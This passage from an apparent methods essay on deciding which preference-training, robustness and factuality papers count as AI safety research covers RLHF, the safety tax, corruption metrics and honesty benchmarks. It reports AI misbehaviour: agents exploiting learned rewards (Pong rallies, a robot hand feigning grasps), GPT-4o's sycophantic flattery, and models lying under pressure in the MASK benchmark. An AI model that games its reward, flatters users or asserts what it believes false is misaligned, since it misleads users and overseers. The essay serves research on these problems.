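where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. The function σ converts the difference in reward into the predicted probability that a rater prefers *y*<sub>w</sub>. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the other 0.5, that probability is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If it scores them the wrong way round, the probability is 27 per cent and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

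In the last step the language model itself wrote answers to prompts from another set of about 31,000, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*)).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y*, and π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the starting model gives it. With β = 0.1, for example, an answer that has become 20 times as likely has 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30 subtracted from its reward. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so without the penalty the language model would learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates.

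These formulas don't include the rater's reasons. One rater may prefer an answer because its code runs, and another may prefer a polite refusal to a plan for robbing a bank, but the reward model receives both choices in the same form. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. But in the final evaluation they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since this was what they "really care about".

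For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with writing, planning and similar tasks, and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so a reward for helpfulness alone tends to favour replies that help with harmful requests. Reward models trained on a mixture learned to handle both, and larger ones did so more reliably.

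*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the company, compares assistants trained with RLHF on helpfulness data alone with assistants trained with RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The second group was significantly more harmless. Since both groups went through RLHF, the difference came from what the raters had judged. This is the main reason a compiler can't decide which papers to include by looking for the name of the method.

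### From simulated backflips to chat assistants

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the method with simulated robots and Atari games. The goal was to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. On a set of standard robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. Results on Atari games, using 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed.

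Their introduction links the work to safety concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values, because a hand-written reward often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. But they measured how well the agents performed, and they also presented the method as a way to extend reinforcement learning to many more problems. Their closest result to a safety finding came from Pong, and it is evidence that a system can exploit a reward learned from people too. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played endless rallies.

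Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. On tasks like summarising, where an answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. Its performance fell on some standard tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team reduced much of this "alignment tax" by mixing some of the original training back in.

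People who want to include RLHF and people who want to exclude it can both cite the result for the small model. By the usual measure of general capability, the tuning made GPT-3 slightly worse at some things and no more knowledgeable, though it made the model easier for people to direct. But a model that users prefer to one more than 100 times its size is worth a great deal to the company that sells it. Much of the disagreement about RLHF comes from using "capabilities" to mean both scores on knowledge tests and usefulness to customers.

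Bai and colleagues then looked at whether the tax is inevitable. Tuning lowered their small models' performance on a wide range of tests. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better after tuning when asked a question directly, and about the same when the prompt included worked examples. One plausible reading is that tuning made it easier to get at abilities the large models already had, since worked examples do the same for an untuned model. Bai and colleagues similarly suggest that tuning improved their programming models by making them better at following instructions.

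"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" presents the capability gains from RLHF, which it calls "alignment bonuses", as a reason to adopt the method, because they leave a developer with little to gain by releasing an untuned model. Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's effect rule, the same gains are a side effect that counts against the method.

### The dispute over its impact

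In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 project, defends his work on RLHF as a necessary first step. He thinks the simplest plausible approach to alignment is for people to evaluate an AI system's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the ones they rate highly. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive for this. More ambitious proposals need the same techniques, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. Christiano thought it would be hard to make progress on such proposals, or to persuade others that RLHF would eventually fail, before anyone had made the basic version work.

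He doesn't extend this defence to all RLHF research. He writes that improving or studying RLHF isn't automatically alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it helps with an important failure.

Critics mainly object that RLHF made AI systems more profitable and so attracted money into the race to build more powerful ones. Christiano had written that RLHF mattered little for revenue at the time, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well. One critic found this baffling so soon after the launch of ChatGPT, and credited ChatGPT with something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT being an easy-to-use chat assistant, open to the public when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He guessed that its release had brought human-level AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks,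 while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

Neither figure rests on much evidence, but there is some evidence on the narrower question of whether imitation would have worked as well as RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73 per cent of the time, which is more than a marginal improvement. Christiano compared RLHF with a stronger alternative, a later OpenAI model trained to imitate the outputs people rated highest, and described the difference as real but modest.

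The critic also pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023, because Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF. Another reader replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier imitation-trained models did not, which suggests that poor training data was to blame. The claim about Sydney's training was an outsider's guess, so it is weak evidence for either side.

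A different reply put the objection as a dilemma. Either companies would have developed RLHF anyway, so the safety researchers who did it first achieved nothing, or they wouldn't have, so those researchers are responsible for the commercial boom that followed. Christiano answered that most research in any field only makes something happen sooner, and that this still matters. He accepted that speeding up commercial progress was a downside, and asked people to weigh its size against the benefits. This answers the dilemma well but leaves the weighing undone. It also limits the first-step argument. Getting a neglected method to work in 2017 may have opened up other safety research, but a paper that makes RLHF slightly cheaper in 2026, when every large developer uses some form of preference training, doesn't have the same benefit.

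### When approval hides a problem

Some critics also worry that RLHF removes behaviour that looks bad but leaves bad behaviour that looks fine. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak supervision, to study what RLHF conceals. He adds that RLHF helps them produce realistic examples of a model misleading the people who evaluate it.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separate problems that better RLHF could fix from fundamental ones, where a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. One fixable problem arose in an experiment where people judged a robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, so it looked as if it was grasping the object. Better camera angles would have helped. One fundamental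 problem is that a reward model learns what people approve of rather than what is good for them, so training favours any mistake that raters fail to notice. In one study they cite, evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries despite having unlimited time.

Someone compiling a list of safety research can separate papers about reward models by whether their methods help people judge work they couldn't otherwise check. A method that predicts raters' choices more accurately will also predict their mistakes more accurately. Helping people judge the work addresses this failure, which ordinary preference training leaves in place, so papers that do it have a much better claim to be safety research.

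The problem appeared publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

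OpenAI was already combining several reward signals, which covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The update added another signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

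OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy, and its safety tests concentrated on malicious users. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

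A rule that counts all preference fine-tuning as safety work would include the training behind this update. In that training, OpenAI added more information about what people liked but, by its own account, probably made the model less safe. A study of why the thumbs-up signal had this effect would count as safety work, and so would a test that could have stopped the release, even though OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to want both. General progress couldn't be relied on to solve the problem, since sycophancy was worse in the more capable chat models in the 2024 benchmark study.

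### Safety training for reasoning models

Preference training plays a somewhat different role in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with rule-based rewards, which a program can assign by checking, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. A further stage then trained the model on human preferences. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quotes DeepSeek's description of this stage as aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". Raters' choices are therefore no longer the main source of improvement in mathematics and code, which weakens the case for treating preference training as capabilities research by default. But neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI described a preference stage devoted to safety alone in their 2025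 accounts.

Safety training can make a reasoning model worse at reasoning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They did this once with SafeChain, a dataset where a long chain of thought precedes each response, and once with DirectRefusal, where a short fixed thought precedes a refusal. They measured reasoning on three math and science tests, and harmfulness as the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

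| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model both more capable and much more harmful. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but also removed the entire gain in reasoning. Because capability fell, the safety improvement can't be attributed to greater capability. Results for two other models were less clear. With SafeChain, one lost only a point of accuracy on the science test but still gave harmful answers to 42.1 per cent of prompts, down from 50.7. The other lost eight points and became no safer.

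The figures for harmful answers don't account for over-refusal. Huang and colleagues treat a request for a Spanish swear word as harmful, though a language student might reasonably make it.

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any fall in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. If performance holds steady or rises, the tax is zero. Several teams have tried to eliminate the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it reports better safety than a reinforcement learning method, with comparable reasoning performance. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*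 (2025), earlier methods reduced the tax but did not fully remove it.

Papers that reduce the tax are harder to classify than papers that measure it, because their only benefit may be preserving reasoning ability that safety training would otherwise destroy, which sounds like capabilities research. But developers are less tempted to skip safety training when it doesn't reduce performance. It seems reasonable to include such a paper if its model is safer than earlier ones at the same level of reasoning, or if it is at least as safe and loses less reasoning ability.

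### A procedure for single papers

A compiler can decide most cases by asking three things about a paper.

1. **What does the reward target?** The answer is in the instructions to raters or the rule that produces the score. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) shows why the algorithm is no guide. In one of its tasks, a language model judges whether a response is harmful, and in another it predicts which answer Reddit readers will upvote. Some methods make the target explicit. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) lists several that score harmlessness separately from helpfulness or derive the reward from written rules.
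2. **Does the paper measure a safety outcome at fixed capability?** Ideally it compares versions of the same starting model and reports general capability and over-refusal for each.
3. **Would a company want the result for product reasons alone?** It helps to imagine a company with no interest in safety and ask whether its customers would still pay for the improvement.

A paper belongs in the overview if it targets a particular harm and reduces it by more than any gain in capability would explain. It doesn't belong if it targets general quality, measures no safety outcome and offers something customers would pay for anyway. If it targets both a harm and general quality and reports the results separately, the compiler can split it. If it targets a harm but doesn't measure capability, the compiler can include it provisionally, with a note.

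Commercial appeal shouldn't rule out a paper that does well on the other two questions, since OpenAI's customers would also have paid for a less sycophantic GPT-4o. This criterion is more useful for breaking ties and advising funders.

For instruction-following, the compiler can ask whom the instruction protects. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether models kept to constraints such as a limit of two paragraphs, which is useful to customers but rarely prevents harm. Harm is more likely to be prevented by training an agent to respect a user's limits when a web page tells it to ignore them, or training a model to follow its operator's safety rules when a user tries to talk it out of them. The 2024 benchmark results fit this division, since rule-following correlated much less with general capability when a user was trying to break the rules. The compiler should exclude a paper that only raises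 obedience in general, unless it also tests harmful instructions.

The procedure can wrongly exclude early work. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper measured no safety outcome, and its method had obvious commercial uses, so a strict application would leave it out. A history of safety research should still include it, with a note that it is there because of what it made possible. Like other effect-based rules, the procedure also can't classify work that doesn't train a model, such as Casper, Davies and colleagues' survey of RLHF's flaws.

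### Three papers

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) studies how to stop reasoning models from complying with harmful requests. It starts from the finding that an open reasoning model was far less safe than an ordinary chat model of the same size and architecture. On questions involving deception, for example, the reasoning model scored 0.35 and the chat model 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is safer. The paper then compares training models to imitate safe responses with reinforcement learning that rewards safety in both the reasoning and the final answer, using the same data for each. Imitation often reduced reasoning ability, and its benefits varied a great deal between models. In an initial comparison, reinforcement learning improved safety and slightly improved performance in mathematics.

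This paper clearly counts as safety research, because the reward targets harm and the team measured reasoning alongside safety. Mathematics scores rose slightly, but better reasoning had gone with worse safety in these models, so it wouldn't be expected to produce the safety improvement. The mathematics test also has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds more than three percentage points. The two safety benchmarks don't check whether the models refuse harmless requests, which is a reason for caution about how good the method is but doesn't change the paper's classification.

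*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) clearly does not count as AI safety research. A person writes comments on a model's draft, the model produces several revisions, and a scoring function picks the one that best reflects the comments. The model then trains on the chosen revisions. The stated goal is output that is "high quality according to human preference judgments", which any company selling a writing assistant would want.

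One of its tests asks models to remove offensive words from a sentence, which could mislead a compiler who skims. The test measures whether a model can carry out a correction, and doesn't show whether the model is less likely to offend anyone unprompted. GPT-3's accuracy on it rose with model size, from 1.0 per cent for the smallest version to 38.5 per cent for the largest.

Bai and colleagues' paper on helpful and harmless assistants is the one to split into its work on helpfulness and its work on harmlessness. The helpfulness work targets what customers want and raised the larger models' scores on general tests. The harmlessness work targets harm directly, and they report that assistants trained only on helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than assistants trained on both. That comparison comes close to holding capability fixed, because the main difference between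 the assistants is the harmlessness data.

| Paper | Target of the training | Safety outcome at fixed capability | Wanted for product reasons alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Yes, with reasoning measured too | Partly, to avoid scandal | In |
| *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* | Quality as people judge it | No | Yes | Out |
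| Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness, with separate data | Nearly, for the harmlessness data | Yes for helpfulness, partly for harmlessness | Split |

A compiler who has to count a paper on both harm avoidance and helpfulness as one item can list it under harm avoidance and note that it also covers helpfulness. Counting it as half a paper would make the total look more precise than the judgement behind it. The split matters more when estimating staff or money, because the same team may have spent most of its time on helpfulness, which customers pay for.

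## Deciding on robustness and factuality

Someone counting safety papers can judge a paper on preference fine-tuning by what its reward targets. This test is less helpful for robustness and factuality, because each term covers several properties of a model, and general progress improves some much more than others.

### What "robustness" covers

A car that reads road signs with a camera may fail in Norway if its developers trained it in California, because the signs and the light are different. This is natural distribution shift. The car may also fail because mud on the lens corrupts its input, or because someone has put stickers on a stop sign to fool it, which is a deliberate attack.

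Field overviews don't give deliberate attacks and incidental failures equal weight. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, define robustness to include both. They searched a map of the scientific literature for groups of papers that cite one another, but left "distributional shift" out of their search terms because researchers use it in so many areas of machine learning. The robustness groups they found held 6,154 papers, about 40 per cent of all the papers in their safety groups. More than two thirds of these robustness papers were in a single group that dealt almost entirely with deliberate attacks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found a lot of robustness research in their review, but it was mostly different research, and their largest group of papers concerned noise and outliers.

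### Natural distribution shift

Better ordinary performance usually brings better performance on unfamiliar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images. They tested each one on data like its training data and then on data from elsewhere, such as satellite photographs from later years or wildlife cameras in new places. For most of these shifts, the two accuracies fell close to a straight line:

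Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy on new data) = *a* + *b* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy on familiar data).

Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so going from 98 to 99 per cent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. The line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation among 219 models on a remade version of the ImageNet test, and for 98.4 per cent among 162 models on the satellite photographs. The fit was looser for the wildlife cameras. When Miller and colleagues changed a model's size, trained it for longer or gave it more data, it moved along the same line.

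A compiler can use such a line as the expected score in the formula for differential progress. If *a* = −0.44 and *b* = 1 for the road-sign reader, a model with 90 per cent accuracy in California should get 80 per cent in Norway, and a model with 95 per cent should get 88.6 per cent. If a team's new model gets 95 per cent in California and 88 per cent in Norway, the team has built a better sign reader but hasn't made it any more robust than its accuracy would suggest. If the model instead gets 92 per cent in Norway, the team has made it more robust than its accuracy would suggest.

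Accuracy on familiar data doesn't reliably predict accuracy on new data in some cases where failure would be dangerous. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides, then tested them on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent (no better than guessing) to 95 per cent at the new one. Much of the difference between hospitals came from how they stained and photographed the tissue. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't make accuracy at familiar hospitals a better predictor of accuracy at the new one. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) narrowed the range but didn't eliminate it.

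Models that do better on familiar data can even do worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data is noisy and includes features irrelevant to the right answer. So it is reasonable to presume that general progress will handle natural shift, but a paper can overturn that presumption by showing that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to performance under the shift it studies.

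### Corrupted inputs and relative corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test of how image classifiers cope with fog, snow, blur, digital noise and similar damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity and scored each classifier in two ways, both relative to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

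Let *E*<sub>s,c</sub> be a classifier's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *E*<sub>clean</sub> its error rate on undamaged pictures. The two scores are

corruption error = Σ<sub>s</sub> *E*<sub>s,c</sub> / Σ<sub>s</sub> *E*<sub>s,c</sub><sup>AlexNet</sup>

relative corruption error = Σ<sub>s</sub> (*E*<sub>s,c</sub> − *E*<sub>clean</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> (*E*<sub>s,c</sub><sup>AlexNet</sup> − *E*<sub>clean</sub><sup>AlexNet</sup>).

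The second score subtracts the mistakes that the classifier would have made without the corruption. Suppose that a new classifier lowers clean error from 25 to 15 per cent and error in fog from 60 to 50 per cent. Its developers can report a 10-point improvement in fog, but fog adds 35 points of error to both the old classifier (60 − 25) and the new one (50 − 15). If AlexNet's error were 45 per cent on clean pictures and 80 per cent in fog, the corruption error would fall from 75 to 62.5 per cent, while the relative corruption error would stay at 100 per cent.

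Something close to this happened in the years after AlexNet. The table shows both scores averaged over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better for both.

| Classifier | Clean error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
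| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that greater accuracy explained most of the apparent progress in robustness up to that point. DenseNet-121 was an exception, since it was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but handled corrupted ones better.

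The larger networks in the table are harder to classify. ResNeXt-101 is a bigger version of ResNeXt-50, and its relative corruption error fell by more than eight points while its clean error fell by only two. Relative corruption error adjusts for accuracy but not for size, so a compiler who wants to exclude everything scaling would have delivered can't rely on it alone. The evidence is clearer when a method changes little else. For example, adjusting image contrast before classification lowered ResNet-50's corruption error from 76.7 to 74.5 per cent, while clean error moved by only a third of a point.

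Relative corruption error also gives a perfect score to a classifier that is always wrong, because such a classifier has no accuracy to lose in fog. The result also depends on how one calculates the loss. In the invented fog example, the old classifier kept 40 of its 75 points of accuracy, a loss of 47 per cent, and the new one kept 50 of 85, a loss of 41 per cent. Measured as a percentage, then, robustness improved a little. An overview should give clean error next to whichever measure it uses. Passengers are better off with the new classifier whichever measure of robustness one uses, because they care about total errors in fog and it makes fewer of them.

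### Deliberate attack

Corruptions such as mud on a lens occur at random, so robustness to them is an average over the conditions a system is likely to meet. Robustness to attack depends instead on the worst input an attacker can find, which is the main reason to expect general progress to help less against attackers.

Suppose a model mishandles one in 1,000 variants of a harmful request. A user who sends one variant will almost never see a failure. Someone who tries 5,000 independent variants will find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or 99.3 per cent. If a better model halves the failure rate, accidental failures also halve, but the persistent user still succeeds 91.8 per cent of the time.

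Attackers may also improve along with the models. In their 2024 benchmark study, Ren and colleagues list this among the arguments for working on robustness. They measured how well 63 image models trained specifically to withstand attack resisted calculated pixel changes, and found that the more accurate models tended to be easier to fool.

For language models, the 2024 correlations between capability and jailbreak resistance were all negative. Later evidence gives little reason to think that reasoning has solved the problem. Huang et al. and Jia et al. both found open reasoning models less safe than comparable models without reasoning training. Both studies compared models with different training, so they don't show what happens when a single model reasons for longer before it answers. The results also don't apply directly to commercial models whose developers have added extensive safety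 training.

Scale hasn't made models reliably robust to misuse either. In Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison, two leading models did well when users openly asked for harm but badly when attackers hid the instructions. A compiler should record which kind of misuse a paper tests, because a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

Some robustness to attack matters even if no person is attacking. Ren and colleagues mention an argument that when a system learns from another network's scores, as a chatbot does from a reward model, training in effect searches for the scoring network's weaknesses.

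A paper's title or stated purpose can be a poor guide to the kind of robustness its method improves. Adversarial logit pairing was designed as a defence against deliberate attacks on image classifiers, and attackers soon got round it. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it made a classifier much more stable under small everyday changes such as noise, blur and slight movements. On one set of small images, it made the classifier's predictions change about 41 per cent less often. An overview can reasonably list the method under robustness to corrupted inputs but not under robustness to deliberate attack.

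### Three kinds of factuality

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a rare drug. If the chatbot has learned the right figure, it can give it, and otherwise it can say that it hasn't instead of guessing. It could also have learned the right figure but give a higher one because its operator sells the drug and has told it to encourage larger orders. The nurse needs the chatbot to have accurate information, to abstain when unsure, and not to assert what it represents as false. A developer can improve any one of these without improving the others.

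Knowing more is part of general capability, so if a paper's only result is that a model answers more questions correctly, the case for counting it as safety research is weak, unless the compiler includes all reliability work. The other two need separate evidence.

### The reversal of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA shows how the answer can change over time. When Lin and colleagues released the benchmark in 2021, larger models did worse on it, so it seemed clear that scaling would make models less truthful.

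By 2024 the trend had reversed. Part of the reason is probably that companies trained their chatbots not to repeat conspiracy theories. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which RLHF and related methods reduced common misconceptions. But Ren and colleagues also found a correlation of 69.7 per cent between capability and multiple-choice scores among base models, which had received no such training. Larger models may have learned the misconceptions first and then, with still more text and capacity, learned that they were false.

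In 2021, there was good evidence for including truthfulness in a list of safety topics. Using the same list in 2024 would have meant counting ordinary scaling as safety progress on that benchmark. But it would also be a mistake to drop the topic and apply the new list to older papers, because that would exclude work that looked necessary at the time and may have helped cause the reversal.

A fixed list of safety topics therefore needs a date. Its compiler can judge each paper by the evidence available when it came out, and recheck each topic before reusing it in a new edition. Narrower entries also help. "Truthfulness" covers knowledge, abstention and honesty, so a change in one can make the whole entry misleading. An entry for "abstaining when unsure" would have stayed accurate when TruthfulQA's correlation with capabilities reversed.

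### Abstaining when unsure

Kalai and colleagues explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. A model can learn to spell by generalising from examples, but some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

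More training text would reduce these errors, but some gaps will always remain. A model can avoid stating falsehoods about them by saying that it doesn't know, which doesn't necessarily require a more capable model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can easily decline to answer, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

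The article also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of questions that each have a single right answer. The first three rows below are the published results, and the last two follow from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Share right when the model answers | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs one point | −4 | −51 |

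o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers because it almost never declines a question. Over 10,000 questions, a user would get 200 more right answers from o4-mini and 4,900 more wrong ones.

This is good evidence that models with similar accuracy can have different error rates. It is weaker evidence about any particular technique, since the models belong to different generations and OpenAI changed much more than their willingness to abstain. Similar accuracy on one quiz also doesn't mean similar general capability. To show differential progress, researchers would train one model in two ways and report all three percentages for each version.

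All three are necessary because a model can also abstain too much. A model that declined every question would make no errors and score zero in the last row, better than both of these models, but it would be useless.

Kalai and colleagues blame how researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

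They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90 per cent, for example, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure should expect to lose one point by answering. A compiler could reasonably include a paper that introduced this kind of grading to an established coding or science benchmark, even though the benchmark's questions test capability.

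### Honesty under pressure

The MASK benchmark tests the third kind of factuality, which is whether a model asserts what it represents as false. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 examples and kept 500 private to detect models that had been tuned to the public ones. Each example has a statement, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent", and the correct answer on whether it is true. It also has neutral questions about the same fact and a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie.

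*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. Some prompts push a model to misreport well-known facts, to hide facts given in its private instructions, or to stand by an earlier falsehood. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

The researchers put the neutral question to the model three times. If the fact had a yes-or-no answer, they also asked two indirect questions. They treated the replies as the model's belief if they all agreed. Another language model then identified the claim in the answer the model gave under pressure, and a program checked whether that claim contradicted the belief. A model that is sincerely mistaken therefore gets a low accuracy score but isn't counted as lying.

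Among the widely used models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. No model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, and evasive answers made up much of the rest. The most capable models were generally accurate on more than 70 per cent of the neutral questions, so ignorance doesn't explain these results.

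Two checks suggest that the benchmark measures something close to lying. The automatic verdicts matched human labels in 86.4 per cent of 150 sampled cases. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true, its replies agreed with the verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time.

There is more doubt about the finding that honesty scores fell as training compute rose. The benchmark records a lie only if the model has a consistent belief to contradict, and larger models gave consistent answers more often. If a small model has a consistent belief in 50 of 100 cases and contradicts 40 per cent of those beliefs, it lies in 20 cases. If a large model has a consistent belief in 90 cases and contradicts 30 per cent, it lies in 27. The large model gets the worse score although it contradicts its beliefs less often. This might explain part of the negative correlation,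 but it gives no reason to think that scaling makes models honest.

Some of the prompts also test something other than honesty towards the user. If a user asks for disinformation and the model writes it, the user isn't deceived, but other people may be. A compiler might prefer to list work on those prompts under resistance to misuse.

A model can become more honest without gaining knowledge. Ren and colleagues raised the honesty scores of two small Llama-2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 per cent just by instructing them to be honest and truthful. Adjusting the models' internal representations raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 per cent. Neither method eliminated lying, but both are clearly safety work, unlike a larger training run.

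### Reliability as safety, and who pays for it

The case for counting all of this work as safety research, even work on plain accuracy, is that unreliable systems injure people. A tumour classifier that does no better than guessing at a new hospital will miss cancers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that false statements by language models in healthcare could be life-threatening. A wrong dose does a patient the same harm even if the error came from ignorance.

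The usual reply is that the market already pays for reliability. Hospitals don't want to buy a classifier that misses cancers, and carmakers can't sell a driverless car that only works in California. Ren and colleagues report a version of this argument, which holds that poor robustness has kept self-driving cars from wider use, so better robustness is better capability. If companies will do the work anyway, a safety funder who pays for it may change very little.

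This reply is strongest where buyers notice failures and suffer the consequences. For example, a hospital that faces malpractice claims has good reason to demand accurate tools. The reply is weaker where the harm falls on someone else, such as a pedestrian, or where failures are so rare that customers can't tell whether a product is safe or just hasn't failed yet.

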